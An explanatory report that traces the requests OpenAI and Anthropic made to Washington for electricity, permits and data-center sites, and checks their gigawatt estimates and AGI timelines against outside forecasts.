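# AI Companies' Requests to Washington for Power and Data Centers, and Their Forecasts of AGI

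## What are these submissions, and what does a reader need to know about power?

Between late 2024 and 2026, the leading American AI companies asked the federal government for help getting electricity for data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. They wanted faster permits, new transmission lines, quicker connections to the grid and, in some cases, public money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also told officials in these requests that AI able to rival human experts was getting close.

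Many of those documents stem from an executive order of January 23, 2025, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave President Trump's advisers 180 days to write an "action plan" for keeping the United States dominant in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public for ideas through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which appeared in the Federal Register on February 6. The notice listed about twenty topics, including data centers and energy consumption. Each respondent could send one submission of up to 15 pages by March 15. NITRD, the federal coordinating office that collected the submissions, counted 10,068 after removing duplicates.

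OpenAI had published what it wanted before the new administration asked. OpenAI (2024) released an infrastructure blueprint in November 2024, and CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024) records its policy chief, Christopher Lehane, presenting it at a Washington think tank the same day. A broader Economic Blueprint followed in January, and OpenAI (2025) described its answer to OSTP as building on it.

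Anthropic (2025) was among the first companies to publish a reply to OSTP, according to Jones's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (2025). Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's reply a week later, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has the same date. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the other respondents. OpenAI (2025) also answered a call for ideas from the Department of Energy, and Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025) reports that it answered another from a group of House members. In October, Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP again, addressing its director, Michael Kratsios.

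The companies also published documents for a general audience in Washington. Four Google executives set out a program in *Powering a New Era of American Innovation* in May 2025 (Porat, Kurian and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) came out in July and OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) in September. In January 2026, Microsoft announced a plan for its own data centers, which Suresh (2026) reported in *Microsoft Unveils Five-Point ‘Community-First AI’ Infrastructure Plan*.

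| Date | Company | Addressee | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 13, 2024 | OpenAI | Public | Infrastructure Blueprint for the US |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI | Public | Economic Blueprint |
| Mar 6, 2025 | Anthropic | OSTP | Response on the AI Action Plan |
| Mar 13, 2025 | OpenAI | OSTP | Response on the AI Action Plan, signed by Lehane |
| Mar 13, 2025 | Google | OSTP and National Science Foundation | Response on the AI Action Plan |
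| By Mar 15, 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | OSTP | Separate responses on the AI Action Plan |
| May 7, 2025 | OpenAI | Department of Energy | Response on AI infrastructure |
| May 2025 | Google | Public | *Powering a New Era of American Innovation*, by Porat and colleagues |
| June 2025 (press report) | OpenAI | House working group on AI and energy | Comments, as reported by Nextgov |
| July 21, 2025 | Anthropic | Public | *Build AI in America* |
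| Sept 2025 | OpenAI | Public | *Electrons Are Destiny* |
| Oct 27, 2025 | OpenAI | OSTP director | Letter and proposals, signed by Lehane |
| Jan 13, 2026 | Microsoft | Public | "Community-First AI" infrastructure plan, as reported by Suresh |

### What force each kind of document has

A submission has no legal force. OSTP promised only to consider comments, and under the National Science Foundation notice, the government could not form a contract by accepting a response as an offer. The notice also required respondents to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution". An official could therefore copy a paragraph from Anthropic's letter into a federal plan without crediting the company, so the absence of a credit is not evidence that a company lacked influence.

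Executive orders bind federal agencies, within the limits of the president's powers. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts the orders that President Trump signed in July 2025 with the AI Action Plan released alongside them, which binds nobody. A president can order an agency to offer land or speed up a review, but he cannot by order spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The January order, in wording common to such orders, applies only so far as existing law and appropriated money allow. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company cannot use it to sue an agency for being slow.

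Agencies usually ask companies for information before offering them anything. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) sought to gauge companies' interest in building on federal sites. *DOE Poised to Fast Track AI Infrastructure Construction on Federal Land* (2025), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that the answers might help the department prepare a later solicitation, the document in which an agency invites proposals to build. Even after issuing a solicitation, the government has committed itself to little until someone signs a lease or a contract.

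The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, and its orders bind the utilities and grid operators under its jurisdiction. Anyone, including companies, can file comments in its proceedings. When FERC issues a rule, it has to respond to the significant objections, which OSTP never had to do. But losing parties can take FERC to court, and the extent of its authority is disputed. In October 2025, the Energy Department proposed that FERC write rules for connecting large electricity users. PJM (2025), which operates the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, then asked whether the courts would agree that FERC had jurisdiction to do so.

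### Capacity, energy and the two jobs of a data center

The companies state their requests in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is one billion watts and measures capacity, the rate at which a power plant can produce electricity or a data center can draw it. Energy is that rate multiplied by time. A one-gigawatt data center running at full capacity for a year uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. At an average load of 80 percent, it would use about 7 terawatt-hours.

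Power plants with the same capacity can produce very different amounts of energy. Over a year, a one-gigawatt nuclear reactor typically produces around 90 percent of its theoretical maximum and an American solar farm with the same rating around 25 percent, so the solar farm yields less than a third as much energy. Running a data center around the clock on solar power therefore takes several gigawatts of panels, plus storage, for each gigawatt of demand. A phrase like "50 gigawatts for AI" is ambiguous because it could mean the capacity of the power plants or the demand of the data centers they serve. Comparisons of how much capacity two countries added in a year can also mislead if one of them built mostly solar.

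OpenAI puts total existing U.S. power capacity at 1,251 GW and describes one gigawatt as roughly enough for a small American city. The Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* puts the needs of many new AI data centers at 0.1 to 1 GW, and likens that to a medium-sized city. Nuclear reactors are a more consistent unit than cities, at about a gigawatt each, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI* uses them to convey the size of OpenAI's estimates.

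AI companies use data centers for training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous quantities of data through it, and inference uses the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) explains why the two make different demands on the grid. Companies train their largest models mainly inside single data centers, where they can link the chips physically, so a training site needs a huge amount of power in one place. Using a model once takes far less computing than training it, but the total grows as more people adopt AI. Inference works better near the customer because distance adds delay, so it suits a wide network of smaller sites.

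The split affects what a company needs from government. Training frontier models (the most capable of the day) requires a few exceptional sites, perhaps with dedicated transmission lines. Inference requires more power in many ordinary places, and demand for it would grow with the number of customers even if no model ever reached human level. The distinction between training and inference has become less clear, though. Lehane told OSTP that OpenAI had found ways to make models more capable by spending more computing power on inference. Anthropic pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and feedback, depends on having the model generate large amounts of text, so some of what looks like inference is now part of training.

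### Permits, transmission and interconnection

A new AI site needs a data center, power plants to supply it and lines to connect the two. Anthropic sorts the regulatory obstacles into permits, transmission approvals and interconnection, and gives typical durations for each. Anthropic has an interest in making the delays look long, but it took the figures from outside studies. Those studies date from April 2023 to January 2025, so the figures don't reflect any of the Trump administration's measures.

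A project may need both land use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities. The best-known federal requirement is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions, including approving projects on federal land. These reviews can take years. An agency can shorten them by declaring a categorical exclusion, which exempts a class of projects from detailed study. NEPA usually does not apply to a data center on private land that needs no federal money or permit, but the developer must still satisfy state and local zoning authorities. Building on federal land can avoid the zoning process but requires NEPA review, so requests for federal sites and for faster NEPA reviews tend to appear together. Anthropic calls state and local zoning one of the most common causes of failure for energy projects,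 though its source is a survey of wind and solar developers, who may not face the same opposition as data centers.

Transmission lines need further approvals, mainly from state utility commissions. Anthropic cites an estimate that new projects since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average to complete. Long lines that cross state borders are especially slow. Lehane gave OSTP the example of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years.

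Interconnection is the approval and engineering work needed to connect something to the grid. Anthropic's figure of four to six years applies to power plants. Data centers are "large loads", the industry's term for very big electricity users, and go through a separate process. FERC overhauled the rules for power plants in 2023 but did not do the same for loads. According to *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, some AI data centers wait years to switch on even where power is technically available. This is not a national average, and local conditions vary a great deal.

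These waits overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the delay. But a developer generally has to obtain every approval except interconnection before starting construction, and Anthropic expects construction of a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years. A site that is to open in 2028 therefore needs its permits by 2026. Some developers gain time by building generators on site, or "behind the meter", which can let a data center start at partial capacity, although states generally require separate approval for those too. Permitting reform would not shorten delays unrelated to regulation, such as the wait for American-made grid components like transformers and circuit breakers, which Anthropic put at about three years.

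### AGI and the question of influence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but the companies do not share a definition. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" for, roughly, a system with the abilities of a Nobel laureate that can work alone for days or weeks. The cover letter that Lehane signed for OpenAI uses "AGI" without defining it. A timeline is a forecast of when such systems will arrive, and two companies that give the same year may mean different systems.

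Anyone following these requests into federal policy has to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a federal measure does what the company asked. The second is whether the company's request caused the measure, which would mean that without the request it would have come later, in another form, or not at all. The third is whether the AGI timeline caused it, which would mean that officials acted because they believed AGI was near.

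A match between a request and a government measure shows that a company got what it asked for, but not that its request influenced the government. Anthropic's own letter of March 2025 commended the administration for already treating energy supply as a "Day 1 priority". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, written just after the comment period closed, observed that officials had made clear what they would support before the comments came in. Many respondents also asked for the same things. Just Security, a law and policy journal, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, a defense think tank and an association of chief executives as all pressing for energy and infrastructure reform, so a measure that speeds up permits will match all five submissions, regardless of who persuaded the government, if anyone did. After the plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* stated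 that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission, a word that could describe either influence or coincidence.

Dates sometimes help show whether a document could have shaped policy. Anthropic published *Build AI in America* on July 21, 2025, one day before the 180-day deadline for the action plan. The published report can hardly have shaped the plan, however closely the two agree, but the March letter and private conversations could have.

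The influence of a company's AGI timeline is harder to trace, because officials could grant everything the company asked for without believing its forecast. They might have wanted new power plants anyway, or wanted to stay ahead of China. Showing that the forecast influenced them would require an official citing it as a reason, or a measure whose size or deadline makes sense only if the forecast is right.

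## How did Anthropic get from a forecast of powerful AI to 50 gigawatts?

Anthropic (2025) forecast powerful AI and requested 50 gigawatts in a ten-page letter to OSTP on March 6, 2025, but did not explain how the forecast led to the request. The forecast is on the second page, and the request is on the seventh, in a part about American prosperity. Only about one page of the letter concerns electricity. Much of the rest deals with government testing of AI models, export controls on chips and the security of AI labs.

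### The definition and the date

Anthropic told OSTP that powerful AI would have four properties:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface open to a person working at a computer, which means text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a capable employee would.
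- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a longer version of the definition in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. It listed six properties, and Anthropic's letter left out the two about quantity. The computers that trained the model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. Amodei added that this matched the size that computing clusters (large groups of linked chips) were likely to reach by about 2027. These two properties were the only parts of the definition with any direct bearing on chips and electricity. The letter kept his summary phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", although the four properties it included describe a single model.

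In the letter, Anthropic forecasts that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This is an earliest plausible date, so an arrival in 2030 would not contradict it. Anthropic was firmer in the web post announcing the letter, where it wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". The post cites Amodei's essay for this expectation, but Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and that there were ways it could take "much longer". Anthropic therefore stayed fairly close to his original guess in its letter to the government but presented it to the public as a prediction.

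The letter is less cautious elsewhere. Anthropic opened it by stating flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", and closed with much the same claim, softened by "we believe". The ten-page letter therefore gave an early date that might be right and a later one, the end of President Trump's term in January 2029, that the company treated as close to certain.

### Three versions of 50 gigawatts

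In March, Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would take networked clusters drawing about 5 GW. It also projected that the country would need tens of additional gigawatts within three years to supply all the leading developers. It then suggested that the government consider a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. Anthropic cited no source for the 5 GW and did not show how it reached 50. Ten developers each training a 5 GW model at the same time would need 50 GW, but Anthropic did not claim that there would be ten. It mentioned that inference would also need power, but did not estimate how much.

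Anthropic was asking for 50 GW for one industry in under three years, which is more than the whole United States added for all purposes in 2024. Anthropic later put China's additions that year at 400 GW and the US total at roughly a tenth of that, or about 40 GW.

*Build AI in America* followed four and a half months later. In it, Anthropic anticipated using a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. The 2027 estimate was 60 percent lower than before, and the paper neither mentioned the earlier figure nor explained the change. The forecast was conditional on the United States first unlocking the potential of its energy sector, so it partly depended on the government doing what Anthropic asked. The paper estimated that the whole American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

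In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the AI sector would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years", in a statement mainly about protecting households from higher electricity prices.

| Date | Power for one training run | Power for US AI | What the total is |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 5 GW by 2027 | 50 GW additional by 2027 | A proposed national target |
| July 2025 | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 | At least 50 GW in total by 2028 | A forecast of need |
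| February 2026 | "Gigawatts", soon | At least 50 GW over several years | A forecast of need |

Dropping the word "additional" lowered the total by only about a tenth. A study by EPRI, the power industry's research institute, and Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, put American AI capacity at around 5 GW in 2025, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. Adding 50 GW to that would have made 55 GW, compared with the July total of 50 GW. The change also affects what the country has to build, because 50 additional gigawatts would require new plants, whereas AI companies could draw part of a 50 GW total from existing ones.

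The extra year mattered more, and the February wording removed the year altogether. The figure stayed at 50 gigawatts while its date, baseline and purpose all changed, so it probably did not begin as a precise calculation. But the July report contains enough information to reconstruct one.

### Rebuilding the arithmetic

The calculation starts with the size of one training run. Anthropic wrote that leading developers and other experts expected a state-of-the-art model to require a 5 GW data center by 2028 to 2030, and that its own projections agreed. It cited a law firm's description of the developers' expectations and, for the experts, IFP, whose researchers had given 2030 as the date for 5 GW clusters. They mentioned 2028 only for one project, a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning. Anthropic therefore took the early end of the range as its own forecast.

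IFP expected clusters of this size because the computing used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year. A developer can absorb some of that growth without a bigger cluster by training for longer or using more of its chips' capacity. But it can't use more than 100 percent of that capacity, and if training would take more than about 14 months, it would do better to start later with newer chips. IFP calculated that the two methods together could shrink the required cluster by a factor of 11 at most, which would offset only about 18 months of growth before developers needed more hardware.

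Epoch AI calculated that computing had grown four to five times a year but the power for the largest training runs had grown only 2.2 times a year, because chips had become more efficient and runs had become longer. The largest runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts, according to S&P Global's account of the EPRI study. At 2.2-fold annual growth, the largest run would draw 1.1 to 1.6 GW in 2028 and reach 5 GW around 2030. To reach 5 GW in 2028, power would have to more than triple every year. The March version, with 5 GW by 2027, would have required roughly sixfold to sevenfold growth two years in a row.

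Other forecasters were closer to the trend line. EPRI and Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The research organization RAND, quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, forecast demand of up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. A training run can span several locations, so it could draw more than RAND's figure. Still, Anthropic's forecast was a year or two ahead of both. Anthropic may have had good reason, since it knew its own plans, which a trend line does not include. But it offered officials no way to check its forecast beyond a reference to its internal projections.

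Anthropic then assumed that "a handful" of American companies would need similar capacity for their most advanced runs, and estimated that they would need 20 to 25 GW in total for training. That total implies four or five companies, which Anthropic did not name, all training at the largest scale at about the same time. At EPRI's estimate of 1 to 2 GW per run, the same companies would need only 4 to 10 GW.

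Inference then roughly doubles the total. Anthropic wrote that many people expected inference to use as much computing and energy as training, or more. The full calculation looks like this:

- Training: 5 GW × 4 or 5 developers = 20 to 25 GW
- Inference: at least as much again = 20 to 25 GW or more
- Total: at least 40 to 50 GW

An even split between training and inference reaches 50 GW only with five developers. With four, inference would need 1.5 times as much power as training. The support for this step is also weaker than Anthropic's wording suggests. IFP, one of Anthropic's two sources, called the split highly uncertain, although its evidence pointed to a roughly even one as the most efficient.

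### Checking the total against Anthropic's sources

Anthropic never wrote out that last line. It took the 50 GW from outside forecasts of the whole industry's demand and used the training figure to show how that demand would break down. It also warned that public estimates varied widely, citing a 2023 forecast that AI would need only 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028 and three newer forecasts that were much higher.

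According to Anthropic, SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, had forecast 80 GW for AI worldwide in 2028, including 56 GW in the United States. These figures are for "critical IT power", the capacity available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other building systems. SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* shows how to convert this into demand on the grid. In its example, the equipment runs at 80 percent of its capacity on average, and the rest of the building adds 25 percent to whatever the equipment uses. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, 56 GW of critical IT power would draw an average of 56 GW from the grid. That is 6 GW more than Anthropic's number and so supports it, though the forecast was already 16 months old.

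RAND had extrapolated from the growth in chip production that AI would need 117 GW worldwide in 2028. Anthropic noted that the United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centers use globally, which would make the American share a little under 58 GW. RAND's worldwide figure for 2027 was 68 GW, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The American share of that would be about 34 GW. On RAND's numbers, Anthropic's March target of 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 was therefore well above what American AI would need in total. Moving the date to 2028 was enough to bring the target into line with RAND's forecast.

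The third forecast, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the hardest to compare. Anthropic quoted it as 74 to 132 GW in 2028, acknowledging that this covered all kinds of data centers but adding that AI would account for the bulk. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024) first estimated that data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours that year, or 37 to 66 GW on average. It then assumed that data centers use half of their capacity on average, so the capacity required is twice as large, at 74 to 132 GW.

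So whether the 50 GW figure fits the laboratory's estimates depends on what Anthropic meant by "capacity", and Anthropic did not give a utilization rate. If AI data centers used half of a 50 GW capacity, they would consume 219 terawatt-hours a year. That is about two-thirds of the laboratory's low estimate for all data centers and 38 percent of its high one, and AI could plausibly account for that share. At 80 percent utilization, they would consume 350 terawatt-hours, which is more than the laboratory's low estimate for all data centers in the country, AI and non-AI combined.

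Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) have since updated the laboratory's forecast in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They expect data centers to use 464 terawatt-hours in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and caution that the generating capacity a grid must add for new data centers may not equal the connection capacity those data centers request. This is a particular problem for the March letter, where Anthropic set its target for new supply as if each gigawatt of demand from clusters required a gigawatt of new generating capacity.

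As an estimate of capacity in 2028, 50 GW is fairly conservative given the three sources. But the sources are less independent than they look, because all of them work from chip production or shipments. If chipmakers sold fewer chips than forecasters expected, all three estimates would be too high. EPRI and Epoch AI, writing a month after Anthropic, thought that American AI could pass 50 GW by 2030, two years after Anthropic's date.

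Anthropic's total also depends on a policy assumption, that the United States must keep pace with global growth to stay at the frontier of AI. Anthropic used this assumption to turn a world forecast into an American one. The 50 GW is therefore what the country would need to keep roughly its present share of the world's AI computing. Someone who thought a smaller share would be enough, or that American companies could safely run some of their data centers in allied countries, would get a smaller number from the same sources.

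### Why the permits had to come by 2026

Anthropic started with an opening date of 2028, allowed up to two years for construction, and arrived at a 2026 deadline for permits. An appendix to the July report lays out a calendar based on these dates for projects on federal land.

| Project | Choosing sites and developers | Main reviews and permits | End of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training data center | July to December 2025 | By June 2026 | Early 2028 |
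| Solar plants and storage | July to December 2025 | By June 2026 | January 2028 |
| Transmission lines | July to December 2025 | By June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Natural gas plants | July to December 2025 | By late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal plants | July to December 2025 | By late 2027 | Late 2028 |

Anthropic called these dates notional targets, not forecasts. It assumed that the government would adopt its proposals, developers would pick good sites, and neither financing nor supply chains would cause serious delay. The dates for gas plants do not include the wait for turbines.

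Even on these terms, the calendar is tight. It starts in the month Anthropic published it, and agencies would have a little over five months to find sites, invite proposals and choose developers. Only the solar plants would be ready when the data centers opened. Gas and geothermal plants would follow most of a year later, so a site that opened on time would at first have to use solar power and batteries, draw electricity from existing plants, or run only part of its load.

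New power plants also had to wait to connect to the grid, usually for four to six years, so a plant that applied in mid-2025 would connect between 2029 and 2031. Anthropic wanted to cut the wait to two or three years, so that the same plant would connect between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The same method makes the March target look close to impossible. If construction takes two years, a data center opening by the end of 2027 needs its permits by the end of 2025, less than ten months after Anthropic wrote to OSTP. The company may have moved its date to 2028 for this reason, but it did not say so.

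### What Anthropic asked the government to do

In March, Anthropic asked the administration in general terms to speed up permits and transmission approvals, work with states on their permitting, consider putting existing federal money into energy projects, and explore using federal property for data centers and power plants. In July it named specific laws and agencies. It stressed that the executive branch could do what was necessary without new powers from Congress, but it also suggested some legislation, including a narrow NEPA exemption for AI data centers on federal sites.

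Anthropic's first proposal was for the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites in the western states for data centers, near land that the Bureau of Land Management could lease for power plants. Anthropic preferred NEPA review to local zoning because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power to hurry a county zoning board. It did not want the government to restrict the choice of power source. It thought solar, batteries and geothermal might be the cheapest options for training sites over the next few years, before advanced nuclear reactors were available.

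To shorten the NEPA reviews, Anthropic asked for a "programmatic" review of AI data centers. An agency would study their typical environmental effects once, before anyone had chosen a site, and could then rely on that study for each project, adding only what was specific to the site. Agencies could also reuse older studies. The Bureau of Land Management had already analyzed solar development on more than 30 million acres of western land, and the Navy had reviewed a data center at an air station in California in 2024.

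Anthropic proposed building transmission lines under a little-used power of the Energy Department. Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 lets the department join private developers in building power lines in regions where two of its agencies, the Western and Southwestern Power Administrations, operate. States can regulate a federal department only where Congress has consented, and by the department's own earlier legal analysis, Congress did not consent here. A line built jointly could therefore go ahead without the state approvals that often take years. Anthropic also cited a similar power in the 2021 infrastructure law. It suggested using these powers for lines of several dozen miles within one state, and argued that federal approval would let the government charge developers for the lines instead of ordinary customers.

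It mostly proposed cooperation on interconnection with utilities, which run the process. Utilities could study more applications together, auction places in the queue, give priority to projects important to national security, or connect a large customer sooner if it agreed to cut its power use on days of peak demand.

If all that failed, Anthropic described two ways to compel a utility to connect a project. The first, the Defense Production Act, lets the president put selected orders for goods and services ahead of others when national defense requires it. Anthropic argued that connecting a customer to the grid is such a service, and would reserve this power for frontier training sites that could not get a connection any other way. The second, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a sudden rise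 in electricity demand. The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days, which is awkward for a data center meant to run for many years. Anthropic conceded that either step could be difficult, politically and in practice.

These compulsory powers depend on a claim about national defense or an emergency. Anthropic argued that leadership in AI was vital to the military advantage of democratic countries. It did not use a forecast of Nobel-level AI within two years, though one would have helped the company most here.

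A second group of proposals dealt with inference, and therefore with the national power supply. Anthropic wanted a single nationwide wetlands permit for data centers, simpler reviews for geothermal plants, and a national goal of at least 2,000 miles of new transmission lines a year. Developers built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s. Anthropic also asked for loans, loan guarantees, and government stockpiles of scarce equipment such as transformers.

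### The warning about moving abroad

In March, Anthropic told OSTP that without enough power, American developers might have to move operations overseas or postpone important research. It wrote that some authoritarian governments were already courting AI companies with cheap energy, and that models trained or stored in those countries would be exposed to theft or coercion. It cited two press articles about data centers in the Middle East as evidence.

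IFP had collected more examples: a data center company had pitched a 5 GW campus in Brazil, Microsoft had put $1.5 billion into an AI firm in the United Arab Emirates, and the asset manager BlackRock was starting a $30 billion infrastructure fund with an Emirati partner. IFP also strengthened Anthropic's case by pointing out that data centers everywhere face the same shortages of chips and memory, so these give companies no reason to leave the United States, whereas a power shortage does.

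But investing in the Gulf is very different from moving frontier training there. In 2024 SemiAnalysis expected data centers in the Emirates to reach 330 megawatts of critical IT power by 2026, and reported Saudi plans for 530 megawatts within a few years. Both figures are far below the power of a single 5-gigawatt cluster, so a company that left to escape American delays would have had to wait for construction in the Gulf too.

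Washington could also stop such a move, since it controls the export of the most advanced chips. In the same letter, Anthropic asked for stricter conditions on countries that wanted to host large numbers of these chips. Blocking the move would not have produced any electricity, and the company would still have faced the delay to its research.

The warning was milder in July. Anthropic asked whether America would "offshore" its AI infrastructure and the jobs that come with it, then wrote much more about China, where it said construction permits typically take three to six months. It also compared more than 400 GW of new Chinese capacity with about a tenth as much in the United States. That comparison relies on a report about record solar and wind construction, and solar and wind farms average well below their full capacity, so the gap in energy is smaller than 400 GW suggests.

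### The forecast drops out

In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic argued that American security and prosperity depended on having the best AI models. Models become predictably more capable as developers use more computing and energy to train them, so the company reasoned that the country that wants the best models has to power the largest training runs. The paper does not repeat the forecast of powerful AI or give any year for its arrival. It uses the words "powerful AI" only in their everyday sense and does not define them.

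Someone who thought Nobel-level AI was decades away could accept every step of this argument, as long as larger models kept improving and customers kept paying for them. Anthropic didn't explain why it left out its forecast of powerful AI. Including it would have raised an awkward question, because data centers that opened in 2028 would have come after the dates the company gave in March for powerful AI.

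In January 2026, Amodei published another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which still argued that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic restated the need for 50 GW in February, it did not mention powerful AI or give a year.

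## What did OpenAI ask for, and what deadline did it give?

OpenAI gave Washington a deadline of 2030, the year by which China aims to lead the world in AI. It never gave a date for AGI in seven policy documents between November 2024 and October 2025. It went almost a year without setting a target in gigawatts, then chose 100 GW of new capacity a year for all electricity users in the country.

### From the first blueprint to the October letter

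OpenAI began on November 13, 2024, with a four-page infrastructure blueprint containing five proposals. The blueprint described China as "fixated on seizing the lead by 2030", a goal that the Chinese government had adopted in 2017, and did not mention AGI. Its only gigawatt figures were for projects waiting for transmission and grid connections: roughly 700 GW of solar, 400 GW of storage and more than 200 GW of wind. According to PYMNTS, Lehane told CNBC at the time that American AI would need about 50 GW by 2030. OpenAI left that estimate out of the blueprint and the six documents that followed. Anthropic would later ask for the same amount of power to be available by 2027.

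OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump took office. The document doesn't mention AGI, gigawatts or 2030. It gives the company's mission as ensuring that "artificial intelligence benefits everyone", without the word "general". The closest thing to a forecast is a promise that AI will "soon" help children do things their parents can't. OpenAI based its case for urgency on the estimated $175 billion that investment funds around the world held for AI projects, warning that China would get the money if the United States did not.

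AGI first appeared in the March filing to OSTP. Lehane (2025) wrote that the American AI sector "approaches" AGI while the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake it by 2030. The 2030 date refers to China's goal, not to the arrival of AGI. Lehane mentioned AGI several times in his five-page cover letter but not in the ten pages of proposals that followed.

In May, Park (2025), OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, told the Energy Department that China was making fast progress toward its 2030 goal. OpenAI left the date out of the summary it posted on its website the same day. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a June paper written partly for European governments, mentions the date twice. Neither document mentions AGI.

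OpenAI again left out the date in September's *Electrons Are Destiny*, which introduced the "electron gap" between Chinese and American additions of power capacity. It also pointed to existing demand: ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and the number of messages they sent was doubling every eight months. On October 27, Lehane (2025) cited both the electron gap and the 2030 deadline in a letter to OSTP and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. He used the words "artificial general intelligence" only to state the company's mission.

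| Date | Document | AGI | Deadline | Power the US would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 13, 2024 | Infrastructure blueprint | Absent | China's 2030 goal | No figure |
| Jan 13, 2025 | Economic Blueprint | Absent | None | No figure |
| Mar 13, 2025 | Filing to OSTP | The sector "approaches" it; no date | China's 2030 goal | No figure |
| May 7, 2025 | Letter to the Energy Department | Absent | China's 2030 goal | No figure |
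| June 2025 | Ideas paper | Absent | China's 2030 goal | No figure |
| Sept 2025 | *Electrons Are Destiny* | Absent | None | No figure |
| Oct 27, 2025 | Letter to OSTP | In the mission statement only | China's 2030 goal | 100 GW of new capacity a year |

A deadline based on a rival's ambition to lead the world in AI is safer than one based on a forecast of AGI, because slow progress in AI can't prove it wrong. But officials can't use it to calculate how much electricity is needed, because OpenAI never said whether leading meant having the best models, the most users or the most computing power, and each would take a different amount.

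Some of OpenAI's requests also fit poorly with the 2030 deadline. Lehane told OSTP that transmission lines can take ten years or more, so a line started in 2025 could easily miss the deadline by five years unless the government drastically changed the process. OpenAI also asked for support for fusion and small nuclear reactors, but Park told the Energy Department that the company was choosing sites by their near-term power and expected advanced nuclear plants later.

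### The three scaling principles

Lehane came closest to a technical argument in the March filing, which set out three "scaling principles". They concern how capable AI becomes with more resources, how quickly it gets cheaper, and how quickly it improves.

Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If going from 1 unit of resources to 10 adds one point of intelligence, adding another point takes 90 more units, for a total of 100. Doubling the resources adds only about 0.3 points.

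Taken alone, that is a reason to stop spending at some stage, because each further point of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. Lehane answered that the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises in even steps. If each point multiplied the value of AI by five, a tenfold increase in spending would bring only a fivefold return, and investors would eventually give up. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier itself keeps rising until it passes ten and stays above it. The economic case for ever larger data centers depends on this claim, which Lehane supported only by saying "we believe". The scaling laws that he called "incredibly precise" don't support it, because they predict a model's performance and not the value of that performance.

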